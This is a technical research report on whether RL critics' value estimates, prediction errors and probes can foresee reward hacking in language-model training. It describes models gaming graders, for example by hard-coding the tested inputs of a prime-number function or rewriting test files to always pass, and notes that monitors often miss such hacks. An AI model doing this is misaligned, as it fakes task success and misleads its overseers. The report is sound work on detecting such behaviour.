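# Using a critic's value estimates to foresee reward hacking

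## Critics, rewards and reward hacking

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its behaviour and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models use it after the initial training on text. The model writes a response to a prompt, a grader gives the response a number called the reward, and an update adjusts the model's probabilities based on that reward. Actor-critic methods use two learned functions. The policy, or actor, is the model being trained to write the responses. The critic predicts how much reward the policy will earn from a given point in a response onward.

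Training can lead a model to exploit flaws in its grader and earn full marks without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. The critic learns to predict the score the grader actually gives, flaws included, so its predictions might reflect an exploit before people notice anything odd in the model's outputs. No published experiment seems to have tested a language-model critic directly as an alarm for reward hacking. The case for it rests on related work: measurements of how accurate critics are, attempts to read value information out of a network's activations, studies in small reinforcement-learning environments, and other early-warning methods.

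### One PPO step on a language model

The standard actor-critic method for language models is proximal policy optimization (PPO). Suppose a prompt asks for a Python function that returns the n-th prime number, and a test suite checks the answer for n = 1, 5 and 10. The policy writes its response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens written so far.

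Then the grader runs. For code it is often a test suite that returns 1 if everything passes and 0 otherwise. For open-ended requests it is usually a reward model, a network trained on people's preferences between responses, which scores the response as a whole. Either way the reward arrives once, at the last token. Many set-ups also subtract a small penalty at each token for drifting away from a frozen copy of the starting model. As Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out, the critic then predicts reward net of those deductions, so a falling estimate may reflect drift and have nothing to do with the task. (Training on reasoning problems often leaves the penalty out.)

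The critic assigns a number to every state along the response. The quantity it aims at is

$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{\ell=0}^{T-t} \gamma^{\ell}\, r_{t+\ell}\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward after token $t$, $T$ is the last token, and the expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the ways in which the current policy might finish the response. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that lie further off; language-model training often sets it to 1. With a pass/fail grader and no drift penalty, $V(s_t)$ is then simply the probability that the response will pass. Write $V_\phi$ for the critic's estimate of this quantity, with $\phi$ standing for the critic's parameters. How close real critics come to the true value varies a good deal.

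From two neighbouring estimates comes the prediction error, also called the temporal-difference or TD error:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_\phi(s_{t+1}) - V_\phi(s_t)$$

With $\gamma = 1$, the prediction error is the reward just received, $r_t$, plus the critic's next estimate, minus its current one. The value after the last token is set to zero. Apart from the drift penalty, $r_t$ is zero until the end, so the prediction error at most tokens is the change in the critic's estimate from one token to the next.

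PPO turns these errors into an advantage, a measure of how much better a token turned out than the critic expected. The usual recipe is generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, write as a weighted sum of prediction errors from the current token onward:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{\ell=0}^{T-t} (\gamma\lambda)^{\ell}\, \delta_{t+\ell}$$

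The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later errors count. At $\lambda = 0$ only the immediate error remains. At $\lambda = 1$, with $\gamma = 1$ and a single reward $G$ at the end, the intermediate estimates cancel and the advantage reduces to $G - V_\phi(s_t)$, the form that *EVPO* (2026) gives for training against a checkable final answer. Smaller values of $\lambda$ lean harder on the critic, which lowers the noise and lets in more of the critic's own mistakes. (The choice also affects which behaviour training encourages.)

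In an illustrative example from Lambert's book, a response ends with a score of 0.73, and the critic's successive estimates are 0.45, 0.55, 0.62, 0.68, 0.71 and 0.73. Ignoring the drift penalty, the prediction errors are 0.10, 0.07, 0.06, 0.03, 0.02 and 0. The advantage at the first state is 0.28 with $\lambda = 1$, about 0.16 with $\lambda = 0.5$, and 0.10 with $\lambda = 0$.

Now the policy update. PPO maximizes the average over tokens of

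$$\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)$$

where $\rho_t$ is the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the response. Tokens with positive advantage become likelier and tokens with negative advantage less likely. The clipping, with a small constant $\epsilon$, removes any gain from pushing a probability further once it has already moved that far in the desired direction. After a few such updates the policy samples a fresh batch.

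A separate update trains the critic by minimizing the squared difference between $V_\phi(s_t)$ and a target. Hou and colleagues use the reward the response received as that target, and so do Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*. If a response scored 1, this update pulls the estimate toward 1 at every state from the first token on, even if the response earned the 1 through an exploit.

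The prediction error needs to be calculated differently for agents that run commands and read the results, because the policy did not write the tools' output. Hou and colleagues skip that output, so the prediction error at the end of an action compares the critic's estimate there with its estimate at the start of the next action. If a command prints "all tests passed", any resulting jump in the estimate appears in the prediction error at the end of the action that ran the command.

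### Separate critic, shared trunk, or none

In language-model training, the critic is normally a separate copy of the model with a different output layer, called the value head, which turns the network's internal activations into a value estimate. *S3AC* (2026), a critic-based method for reasoning, uses a linear value head, $v_t = w^{\top} h_t$, where $h_t$ is the vector of activations at token $t$ and $w$ is a vector of learned weights. The rest of the critic can be initialized from the reward model, a practice Lambert traces to OpenAI's InstructGPT, or from the policy as it was just before reinforcement learning. A separate critic can also receive information that the policy lacks. For example, Wei and colleagues trained agents that work in a computer terminal, and gave the critic the grading tests and the target state of the machine.

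All this takes a lot of computing resources. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, lists four models that PPO has to maintain during training: the policy, the frozen reference copy, the reward model and the value model.

A less compute-intensive design attaches the value head to the policy's own network, so the policy and critic share a trunk. The two training objectives can then conflict because both update the shared weights. *A New Perspective on Transformers in Online Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (2025) found that, in simulated control tasks, sharing a transformer between actor and critic destabilized training unless the shared part stayed frozen during the critic's updates. *ADAPT* (2026), a navigation system for industrial sites, similarly blocks the critic's gradients from reaching the trunk, so training the value head doesn't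 alter the policy activations it uses. Wei and colleagues name one recent language-model method, SAPO, that shares the policy's trunk with the critic, and the design seems uncommon among such methods.

Then there is training with no critic at all. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which became popular through the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek's R1 model, samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares each one's reward $r_i$ with the rest:

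$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma_r$ is its standard deviation. If two of eight responses pass the tests, the average is 0.25, each passing response gets an advantage of about 1.73, and each failing one gets about −0.58. Every token in a response gets the same advantage. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

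The group average is a rough value estimate for one state, the prompt alone. It can be computed only after the grader has scored the finished responses, and it gives no estimate for any point within them, so a monitor can't use it to track how expected reward changes as a response is generated.

### How common critics are now

This matters because GRPO and related critic-free methods have become the default, at least in open research. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), a survey of agents that search and synthesize information, found that most of the recent papers used GRPO, while a second line of work used PPO. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same shift across post-training generally, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls GRPO "rapidly becoming the standard for agentic training". Hugging Face's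 *TRL v1.0* (2026), the release announcement for a training library with about three million downloads a month, lists GRPO and another critic-free method among the stable trainers, while the *TRL* documentation marks the PPO trainer as experimental. Memory is a large part of the reason. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's guide, estimates that dropping the critic frees close to half the memory a run needs.

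Critics are coming back into use, though, mainly for long agentic tasks. GRPO has to wait for the slowest response in each group, which wastes time when some attempts take far longer than others. Hou and colleagues therefore sample one response per prompt and compare it with a trained critic's estimate. Their method was used in the agentic training of GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters. When they replaced the critic with a running average of recent rewards for each prompt, accuracy on a 2025 mathematics competition fell from 97.3% to 79.8%. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) lists two other critic-based methods for long responses, VC-PPO and VAPO, and proposes a third.

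Wei and colleagues ran more than 1,200 training runs to find out when a critic is worth using, and found that it depends mostly on how many attempts can be run. For terminal agents, PPO, which uses a critic, matched GRPO, which doesn't, with 128 attempts per update instead of 512, and took an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. At 2,048 attempts per update, the two methods performed equally well, and GRPO used 18–29% less compute.

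The return to critics has limits. *Li²SAO* (2026) notes that the pretrained value model behind Hou and colleagues' results is closed-source. In a lightweight reproduction without that model, the critic-based method beat GRPO on agentic tasks but lost to it on single-turn reasoning. Training on one response per prompt also doesn't require a critic. In *FlashREINFORCE*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model this way for 1,450 updates, using the batch's average reward as the baseline.

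So a critic is most likely to be at hand in long agentic training, where attempts are expensive. That happens to be a setting in which the policy has files, tests and tools to tamper with. Elsewhere, someone who wanted a critic's estimates would have to train one for the sake of monitoring. (Closed laboratories publish too little about their training to say how many of them keep one anyway.)

### Reward hacking

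In the earlier example of a function that returns the n-th prime, the policy might open the test file, see that the tests check only n = 1, 5 and 10, and write three if-statements that return 2, 11 and 29. Every test passes and the reward is 1, but the function is useless for any other n. A cruder hack is to edit the test file so that it always passes. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists such test rewriting among the typical exploits of coding agents.

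The reward used in training is a proxy reward, a stand-in for what the developers want. A gold reward is a better measure of the intended goal and is not used in training; here it might be a check on a hundred other values of n. Reward hacking means earning high proxy reward while failing the intended task. Wang and colleagues write the proxy gap as $\Delta = r^{\star} - \tilde{r}$, where $r^{\star}$ is the true objective and $\tilde{r}$ is the proxy. The three if-statements score close to 0 on the true objective and 1 on the proxy, so the gap is about −1. Other hacks are less obvious, such as flattering the user or padding answers because the reward model gives longer ones higher scores.

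Some theorists define reward hacking more strictly. Wang and colleagues cite a formal definition on which it occurs only when optimizing the proxy lowers expected performance on the true reward. A policy that hacks one prompt in a hundred and improves on the rest may not count as reward hacking under that definition. The looser sense is more useful for early warning because it applies to single responses, which lets us define a hack rate, $h$, as the share of sampled responses that are hacks.

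### Three warning signs, and what "before" means

A probe is a small, often linear predictor that researchers fit to a network's activations to test whether the activations carry particular information. A value probe predicts future reward.

One proposed warning sign is a high expected reward partway through a suspicious response. If the policy's activations already encode it, a value probe might detect it, even in training without a critic. Another sign is a spike in the critic's prediction error, since a newly found exploit should earn more reward than the critic predicted. A third proposal is to compare the critic with the reward model and look more closely where they disagree.

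All of these promise a warning before the hack appears in the model's outputs, and that phrase has at least three meanings.

Foreseeing reward hacking can mean detecting it before hacks become frequent in training. The onset is the training step at which hacking becomes sustained, and the lead time is how many steps earlier the signal crosses its alarm threshold. By the time it does, the policy has usually produced some hacks, so the claim is only that the signal appears while they are still rare. If the hack rate is 0.5% and each update uses 128 responses, the batch size in Hou and colleagues' experiments, nearly half of all batches will contain at least one hack. The critic trains on every response, whereas a person who reads ten responses per batch has about a 5% chance of seeing a hack in that batch. The critic could therefore provide a useful lead, provided that so few examples change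 its value estimates detectably.

Foreseeing a hack can also mean predicting it before the policy writes the exploit in a given response, with the lead time measured in tokens. In the prime-number case, the critic's estimate might rise when the policy opens the test file, or only after it writes the first if-statement. A partial response in which the hack has already begun is called an exploit prefix. If the estimate rises only at that stage, the critic has detected a hack in progress. That may still be early enough to stop the response, but it shows less foresight than a rise when the policy opens the file. Both probably depend on the critic having trained on similar hacks earlier in the run.

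In the strictest sense, foreseeing a hack means predicting it before any hack has been sampled. The critic has then not been trained on any rewarded examples of the exploit, so a high value estimate for it would have to come from generalization. A critic that began as a copy of the reward model might produce such an estimate, since it may inherit the reward model's bias toward, say, long answers before the policy has learned to write them. When the grader is a test suite, there is no reward model to copy, and the critic would have to extrapolate from other outputs that earned reward.

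## What a value estimate can and cannot say about a hack

A perfect critic's estimate would equal the true value at every state. Real critics are less accurate, and training them better won't let us learn anything about a hack that we couldn't learn from a perfect critic's estimates. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume a pass/fail grader, no discounting and no drift penalty, so the value is the probability that the response will pass.

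### Two ways to pass, one number

A grader with a loophole gives a hack the same reward as a solution. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) trained models on programming problems with planted loopholes. Code that compiled earned 0.5, and it earned another 3 if it passed either the real tests or a weaker check that the loophole exposed. In one environment, the weaker check was a test function that the model could write. A correct program earned 3.5 there, and so did a useless one with a test function that approved anything, so a perfect critic would predict 3.5 for both.

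Now take the value at the prompt, before the policy has written anything. Let $q$ be the honest success rate, meaning the share of non-hacking responses that pass, and let $h$ be the hack rate. If the grader accepts every hack, then

$$V = h + (1-h)\,q$$

| Hack rate $h$ | $V$ if $q = 0$ | $V$ if $q = 0.30$ | $V$ if $q = 0.90$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.307 | 0.901 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.91 |
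| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.95 |

With $q = 0.30$, a hack rate of 1% raises the value by only 0.007. At a hack rate of 50%, which Deng and colleagues treat as the onset of hacking, the value reaches 0.65. On easy prompts, hacking barely raises the value, because most responses that turn into hacks would have passed anyway.

Suppose the value climbs from 0.30 to 0.37 during training. Hacking at a rate of 0.10 would explain it. So would an honest improvement in $q$ from 0.30 to 0.37 with no hacking at all, or a fall in $q$ to 0.20 with a hack rate of about 0.21. There is one equation and two unknowns, and solving it for the hack rate,

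$$h = \frac{V-q}{1-q}$$

requires a figure for $q$ from somewhere other than the critic. A steady value isn't reassuring either. If the hack rate rises from 0 to 0.10 while honest success drops from 0.30 to about 0.22, the value stays at 0.30.

The prompt-level value gives an upper bound on the rate of successful hacks, since successful hacks can't outnumber passing responses. A value of 0.05 means that at most one response in twenty is a successful hack. The bound is useful on hard prompts but has very little use on easy ones, where the value is high.

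Real hacks also fail sometimes. In some attempts that Deng and colleagues count as hacks, the model writes a harmful test function around code that fails the real tests. If the grader accepts a share $a$ of the hacks, the value becomes $ah + (1-h)q$, and more hacking lowers it whenever $a$ is smaller than $q$. Hacking could therefore lower the value at first, while the policy's exploit still often fails.

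Even an exact figure for $h$ would describe only the present, because the value is an expectation over what the current policy would write. As *$V_0$* (2026) points out, an ordinary critic therefore needs continuous updates to track a changing policy. Deng and colleagues found that a model with a higher hack rate before training could take longer to reach onset than one with a lower rate. Prompt order, learning rate and the number of responses per prompt shifted the onset, which also varied between repeated runs of the same recipe.

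### Tasks with no honest solution

The ambiguity disappears if honest success is impossible. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) makes existing coding tasks impossible by altering their tests. According to *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), the benchmark changes one expected value in some tasks and, in others, adds an assertion that contradicts another. No correct solution can pass, so $q = 0$ and $V = h$.

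A critic can be calibrated this way only if it has first learned that the tasks are impossible. If it has trained only on solvable tasks that look much the same, it may go on predicting the usual success rate. Adding impossible tasks to ordinary training would correct this, but it would also encourage hacking, because hacks would be the only responses to those prompts that earned any reward. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) gives some idea of the danger. In its experiments, a small model received a hidden bonus for using the word "silver" while it worked on a visible writing task. Half of the responses contained the word after 38 steps when the visible task was practically unreachable, and after 58 steps when the model could gradually improve at the task.

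One could instead sample responses to impossible tasks and leave them out of the policy's updates. Every pass on these tasks would be a hack, though, so counting passes would give the hack rate without a critic. That rate may also differ a lot from the rate on solvable tasks. *EvilGenie* (2025), another hacking benchmark, argues that hacking on solvable problems is more worrying, and notes that many of the hacks in *ImpossibleBench* consist of correcting a faulty test.

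### Inside the response

The prompt-level value averages over every response the policy might write, and the value partway through a response averages only over the ways the policy might finish it. The same formula holds at any state $s$, where $h(s)$ is the probability that the finished response will be a hack, given the text so far, and $q(s)$ is the probability that it will pass if it isn't a hack.

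Return to the function for the n-th prime, and suppose the policy has just replaced the test file with one that always passes. Almost nothing it writes afterwards matters. On this exploit prefix $h(s) = 1$, so the value is 1. If the hack rate at the prompt was 0.01, the true value has jumped from 0.307 to 1 in a few tokens. (In the other 99% of responses it slips from 0.307 to 0.30 as the chance of a hack passes.)

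The size of the jump is $(1-h)(1-q)$. With $q = 0.30$, it is 0.69 at a hack rate of 0.01, 0.63 at 0.10 and 0.35 at 0.50. When hacks are rare, the signal inside the response is therefore at its largest and the signal at the prompt is almost zero. If a critic can give an early warning at all, it is most likely to do so inside the response.

Steps that merely hint at a hack can be informative too. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, derive how the true value changes with each token $a_t$ when the reward $R$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure:

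$$\operatorname{logit} V(s_{t+1}) - \operatorname{logit} V(s_t) = \log\frac{\Pr[a_t \mid s_t, R=1]}{\Pr[a_t \mid s_t, R=0]}$$

The logit of a probability $p$ is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. A token raises the value if it is more common in responses that pass than in those that fail.

Suppose the policy opens the test file in every hack and in 5% of honest attempts, and that looking at the file doesn't change an honest attempt's chances. At a hack rate of 0.01, about 8.1% of passing responses and 5% of failing ones open the file. The value after opening it would be 0.30 with no hacking, about 0.42 at a hack rate of 0.01, and 0.78 at a hack rate of 0.10. If the hack rate rose from 0 to 0.01 during training, the value at this step would therefore rise by 0.12, while the value at the prompt would rise by 0.007.

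Honest work also produces jumps in value. Wang, Li and colleagues estimated true values in mathematical reasoning by sampling many continuations from points along a response. A correct counting step raised the value by 0.430, and a false claim about the solutions of an equation lowered it by 0.992. A jump means that the outcome has become more certain, whether through insight or cheating. It is also useful only if the critic can detect it, and trained critics' estimates often vary much less along a response than the true value does. When the true value fell by 0.992, the critic's estimate rose by 0.036.

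Timing may separate hacks from solutions better than the size of the jump. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) assume that exploiting a loophole usually takes less effort than solving the task. Their method, TRACE, cuts off the model's written reasoning at several points, forces an answer at each one and averages the proxy reward those answers earn. A model that solves the problem honestly needs most of its reasoning to get the reward, whereas one that relies on a leaked answer can get it almost immediately. In one test with a 3-billion-parameter model, TRACE detected hacks in mathematics with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed hacks and false alarms) near 1.0, while a language model reading the same reasoning levelled off near 0.7.

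TRACE forces the model to answer early and measures the reward it could get by stopping there, whereas a critic's value is the average reward it would get by carrying on. If a policy copies a leaked answer on nearly every prompt, its value is already close to 1 at the prompt, so there is no jump to detect. TRACE can still detect such a policy because it compares the model's score with its score before training. But that baseline is too high if the model already hacked before training, and the score can also rise without any hacking when a model pads its reasoning on easy problems.

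Evidence from EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* suggests that the jump may come late in a response for the first hacks in a run. The paper fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on coding exploits, using supervised examples instead of reinforcement learning, and saved checkpoints along the way. At an early checkpoint with an exploit rate of 0.45%, 62.5% of the exploits followed reasoning with no exploit-related words such as "cheat" or "bypass". Most of these hacks looked accidental. When the exploit rate had reached 6.6%, only 16.7% of the exploits lacked such words, and in the rest the first such word typically came 41% of the way through the reasoning. If a hack is accidental, the value may not rise until the policy writes the offending code.

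A model that starts reasoning toward a hack doesn't always finish it either. The researchers also started the model's reasoning with passages that leaned toward an exploit. At the first checkpoint, the most effective kind of passage led to a finished exploit about 4% of the time when it was 5 words long and 19% when it was 100 words long. With $h(s) = 0.19$ and $q(s) = 0.30$, the value would be about 0.43, whereas it would jump to about 1 for a policy that reliably finishes the hacks it begins.

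Once a hack has succeeded, the state may look much like honest success from the inside. Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, found a direction in the activations of the model Qwen3.6-27B that tracks how badly a task is going. It isn't a value estimate, though one might expect it to fall as expected reward rises. On impossible coding tasks it climbed over the ten turns before the model first tampered with the tests, and by the end of the run it had fallen close to its level on solvable tasks. No fixed level marked a hack: 73% of the runs that never cheated reached, at some point, the level at which other runs cheated. The rise within a run was more informative. (The pattern was weaker in one of the other two models and largely absent in the other.)

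### Warning before the first hack

A critic is unlikely to predict an exploit before the policy has sampled it. The critic trains on responses that the policy has written and the grader has scored, so it can learn that an exploit earns a high score only after the policy has used it and received one.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a run with 512 responses per training step, 16 for each of 32 questions. That run had no critic, but its batch size can serve as an example. At a hack rate of 0.01, a batch that size contains about five hacks on average and has about a 0.6% chance of containing none. If $q = 0.30$, about 157 of the responses pass, and someone reading only those would find roughly one hack in every 31. By the time the critic's value estimates reflect the exploit, the training logs already contain examples of it.

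People may still overlook these exploits. In the coding version of the test described above, the language model that read the reasoning scored below 0.1 because the hacked reasoning looked like honest work. So a critic's value estimates could reflect an exploit before anyone notices it. The argument above does not rule out this weaker claim.

This limit on the critic is less serious because the policy shares it. Reward can't directly reinforce a hack that the policy has never produced. In another experiment, Prime Intellect rewarded a model for using the word "Tuesday" in stories about an ancient forest. The model used it in 0.16% of its stories before training, so with 128 responses per step, only about one batch in five would have contained it at first. After 100 steps, it appeared in 47.7% of stories. The first examples probably appeared within a dozen or so steps, and most of the increase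 came later. A critic that learned from those first examples could still have given warning long before the word became common.

Getting a warning before the first hack is also difficult in practice, because a critic can only score the states it is given. If no response contains the exploit, there is no exploit prefix to score, and the value at the prompt has hardly moved. A researcher would have to supply the prefix, perhaps by writing one or by taking reasoning from a copy of the model trained to hack, as EleutherAI did. It would still be unclear whether a critic that has never trained on the exploit would give that prefix a high value.

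A critic might foresee a hack on a prompt where the policy has not yet tried it, by generalizing from similar states. Deng and colleagues found that reinforcing a hack on one prompt can raise the hack rate on others. One of the most influential hacks in their runs returned fixed answers for three particular inputs and 0 for everything else. A critic trained on such a response to one problem might well assign a high value to the same trick on a second problem before the policy tries it there. Its estimate would then give advance warning about the second problem, although the logs would already contain the exploit from the first.

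Data from other policies could extend this. *S3AC* compared a critic pretrained on responses from policies of different strengths with one pretrained only on the initial policy's responses, and the critic with the more varied data predicted rewards better early in training. *Le Critique* (2026) suggests reusing pretrained critics across many runs. If an earlier or stronger policy had found the loophole, a critic pretrained on its responses could assign a high value to the exploit before the current policy discovers it. Neither paper tested this on hacks. A critic might also generalize wrongly and give a low value to three if-statements with fixed answers, because they look a lot like the unfinished programs that have failed tests throughout training.

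The other exception is a critic that starts as a copy of the reward model. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), a guide to reproducing an early summarization system, notes that the two networks give identical outputs at first, so the critic starts with all of the reward model's errors.

This inheritance is of limited use. Reward models learn to score a response at its last token, and *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) shows that they tend to give lower scores at earlier tokens, where the text is less complete. The copied critic is therefore least reliable partway through a response, when a warning would be most useful. The paper addresses this by training the critic to convergence on a fixed policy's responses before reinforcement learning begins. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023), critics initialized from a reward model and from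 an ordinary fine-tuned model gave similar results. The critic keeps learning the reward model's errors on responses the policy writes, but it may well lose what it inherited about other responses.

A critic initialized from the reward model starts with no information that the reward model lacks. *Pretrain Value, Not Reward* (2025) makes the general point that a value signal derived from a fixed reward model adds no information beyond the preference data behind that model. Anyone who suspects a bias toward long answers can therefore test the reward model directly by having it score some long, empty answers. Some critics inherit nothing from the reward model at initialization. The critic in *Le Critique*, for example, began as a copy of the base policy with a random value head.

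### What to compare the estimate with

A value estimate can warn of hacking only when compared with a second quantity that responds differently to hacking and to honest progress. Gold reward is the most direct choice. If every hack fails the gold check and every honest success passes it, the expected gold reward is $(1-h)q$, and subtracting it from $V$ leaves exactly $h$. With $q = 0.30$ and $h = 0.10$, the proxy value is 0.37, the gold value is 0.27 and the gap is 0.10. If there is no hacking and honest success rises to 0.37, both values are 0.37 and the gap is zero.

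*BAITBENCH* (2026) uses a comparison of this kind to judge agents on machine-learning tasks. It plants a shortcut in the public data but not in the held-out data, and treats a gap between the two scores as evidence of hacking. The comparison depends on an accurate gold check, and *EvilGenie* found incorrect programs that passed even the held-out tests. A gold check on the code would also miss cases where a model solves the problem but still rigs the test function, which Deng and colleagues count as a hack.

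If finished responses have gold scores, though, one can count those that pass the proxy and fail the gold check. The critic is useful only where no gold score exists yet, such as partway through a response. Its estimates there could be compared with those of an outcome reward model, which, as Lambert explains, predicts at every token whether the response will end up correct. If the outcome reward model's labels came from the gold check, the difference between the two predictions at state $s$ would estimate $h(s)$. But outcome reward models learn from a fixed set of labelled responses, while the critic follows the policy as it changes, so their predictions could come to differ even without any hacking.

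Comparisons with earlier training take less work. They can use the critic's own earlier estimates, a frozen copy of the critic, or the point in a response at which the initial policy's value usually rose. Honest improvement also changes the results of these comparisons, so they can only pick out responses that deserve a gold check. That could still save a lot of reviewing. Suppose, for illustration, that the value rises unusually early in 80% of hacks and 5% of honest passes. In the batch of 512 with a hack rate of 0.01, flagging early rises would pick out about 12 responses, four of them hacks. About one in three responses a reviewer checked would then be a hack, compared with one in 31 without the flag.

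## How accurate the critics of language models are

A perfect critic's estimate would jump as soon as the policy began a hack that reliably worked. To see how closely real critics' estimates follow such changes, researchers compare the estimates with Monte Carlo values. To calculate a Monte Carlo value, they cut a response off partway, have the policy finish it many times from that point, and average the rewards. With a pass/fail grader, this value is the share of continuations that pass.

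### Critics against sampled continuations

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind in *VinePPO* (2025, first released in 2024). They used PPO to train DeepSeekMath, a 7-billion-parameter model, on competition mathematics, and sampled 256 continuations from each reasoning step to estimate a reference value. They counted the critic's estimate as correct if it fell within 0.05 of that value. The critic's accuracy started low and rose to about 65% during training.

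VinePPO drops the critic and estimates each step's value from nine continuations. It scored 70–90% on the same test. Nine samples can only give multiples of one ninth, so when the reference value is 0.5, the closest possible estimates, 4/9 and 5/9, both miss by more than the allowed 0.05. The score can be that high only because most steps have a true value near 0 or 1. Those steps should be easy for a critic too, but PPO's critic often gave high estimates to nearly hopeless states and low estimates to states almost certain to be rewarded, which would include the prefix of a working exploit.

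Kazemnejad and colleagues also sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the critic gave its highest estimate to the best one. For most of training, the critic did little better than chance. Its errors grew as the reasoning went on, perhaps because early steps resemble the training data closely enough for the critic to memorize their values, while later steps are more varied. Despite these errors, the critic's explained variance, a standard measure of fit, was at a healthy level of 0.7 to 0.9.

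When a critic is trained alongside a policy, the values it has to estimate change as the policy changes, which might explain some of these errors. In *Hista and Numca*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed that difficulty by freezing the policy. Their State Value Estimation Benchmark began with about 1,000 mathematics problems and 5,000 partial responses, each with a reference value estimated from 20 continuations. They compared the critic with the group average that GRPO uses, taken over 40 responses to the same prompt.

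The group average differed from the reference by 0.164 on average. The PPO critic differed from it by 0.169 or 0.161 on problems outside its training data, depending on the $\lambda$ used to train it, and by 0.158 or 0.152 on problems it had trained on. Its estimates were close to the group average, so it had apparently learned how hard each problem was but very little about how a particular attempt was going.

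The absolute errors look worse than they are. With only 20 continuations behind each reference, even an exact estimate would miss by about 0.09 on average at a state whose true value is 0.5. This noise affects every method, though, so the ranking still means something. Chen and colleagues repeated the test in five domains with a larger policy of 3 billion parameters:

| Domain | Group average | PPO critic | Hista | Two continuations |
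|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with many numerical steps | 0.175 | 0.159 | 0.142 | 0.133 |
| General mathematics | 0.208 | 0.187 | 0.145 | 0.160 |
| Science | 0.215 | 0.198 | 0.173 | 0.188 |
| General questions | 0.202 | 0.185 | 0.157 | 0.139 |
| Programming | 0.157 | 0.144 | 0.119 | 0.113 |

The critic in this table had trained on the benchmark's problems but beat the group average by only 8–10%. In programming, the domain closest to test tampering, the critic was less accurate than averaging two sampled continuations. It was also less accurate than Hista, which has no critic and averages the rewards of responses whose hidden activations resemble those of the current one. The activations seem to hold information about value that the critic did not learn to extract.

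### Value Flattening

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for these results in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*. They trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on mathematics and estimated the value at 19 points in each of 64 responses by sampling 128 to 256 continuations per point. These Monte Carlo values often changed sharply from one point to the next, but the critic's estimates barely moved, and sometimes they moved in the wrong direction. Li and colleagues call this Value Flattening.

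Part of the cause lies in the critic's loss. If the only reward comes at the end, and $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ are both 1, every state in a response has the same training target, the final reward $R$. Let $v_t$ be the critic's estimate at token $t$ and $\bar{v}$ its average over the $T$ tokens of the response. Each error then splits into two parts:

$$v_t - R = (v_t - \bar{v}) + (\bar{v} - R)$$

Squaring this gives a cross term, $2(v_t - \bar{v})(\bar{v} - R)$. It vanishes when we average over the response, because deviations from an average sum to zero. What remains is the split that Li and colleagues describe, with the mean and the variance taken over the tokens of the response:

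$$\operatorname{mean}_t\left[(R - v_t)^2\right] = (R - \bar{v})^2 + \operatorname{Var}_t(v_t)$$

The first term measures how far the average estimate is from the outcome. The second is the variance of the estimates within the response, which adds to the loss even when the variation is accurate.

For a response that passes ($R = 1$) with estimates of 0.3, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9, the squared errors are 0.49, 0.49, 0.01 and 0.01, which average 0.25. The average estimate is 0.6, so the first term is 0.16, and the variance is 0.09. A critic that predicted 0.6 at all four states would have a loss of only 0.16 on this response.

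Averaged over many responses, however, the true value still gives the lowest loss, as Wang, Li and colleagues prove in an appendix to *TPPO*. At a state where a share $p$ of continuations pass, an estimate $v$ has an expected loss of $(v-p)^2 + p(1-p)$, which is smallest at $v = p$. Suppose the four estimates above are the true values, with a third of responses going on to states worth 0.9 and the rest to states worth 0. Predicting the true value everywhere then gives an average loss of 0.12, compared with 0.21 for predicting 0.3 everywhere and 0.30 for predicting 0.6 everywhere, which did well on the one successful response.

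Flattening is therefore a failure of learning. The target is sound, and a critic with enough data and capacity would learn the jumps. But a single response provides no evidence about which of its states were better. The critic can learn this only by comparing different responses, and until it does, the variance term pushes its estimates together.

Li and colleagues point to a second cause. Neighbouring states differ by one token, so their activations are nearly the same. With a linear value head, the update from token $t$ is proportional to $(v_t - R)\,h_t$, where $h_t$ is the activation vector. Adjacent tokens therefore push the weights in almost the same direction, and a response thousands of tokens long does this thousands of times based on one outcome.

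The same thing happens outside language models. In FrozenLake, a small game in which an agent crosses a grid to a goal while avoiding holes, a square's true value is the chance of reaching the goal from it. As Li and colleagues enlarged the grid without changing the training set-up, the critic's value estimates became smoother across the grid and less accurate.

Over training, PPO's critic became better at telling passing responses from failing ones by its average estimate, even as a smaller share of the variation in its estimates lay within responses. This improvement doesn't necessarily help a monitor tell successful hacks from honest solutions, because both pass.

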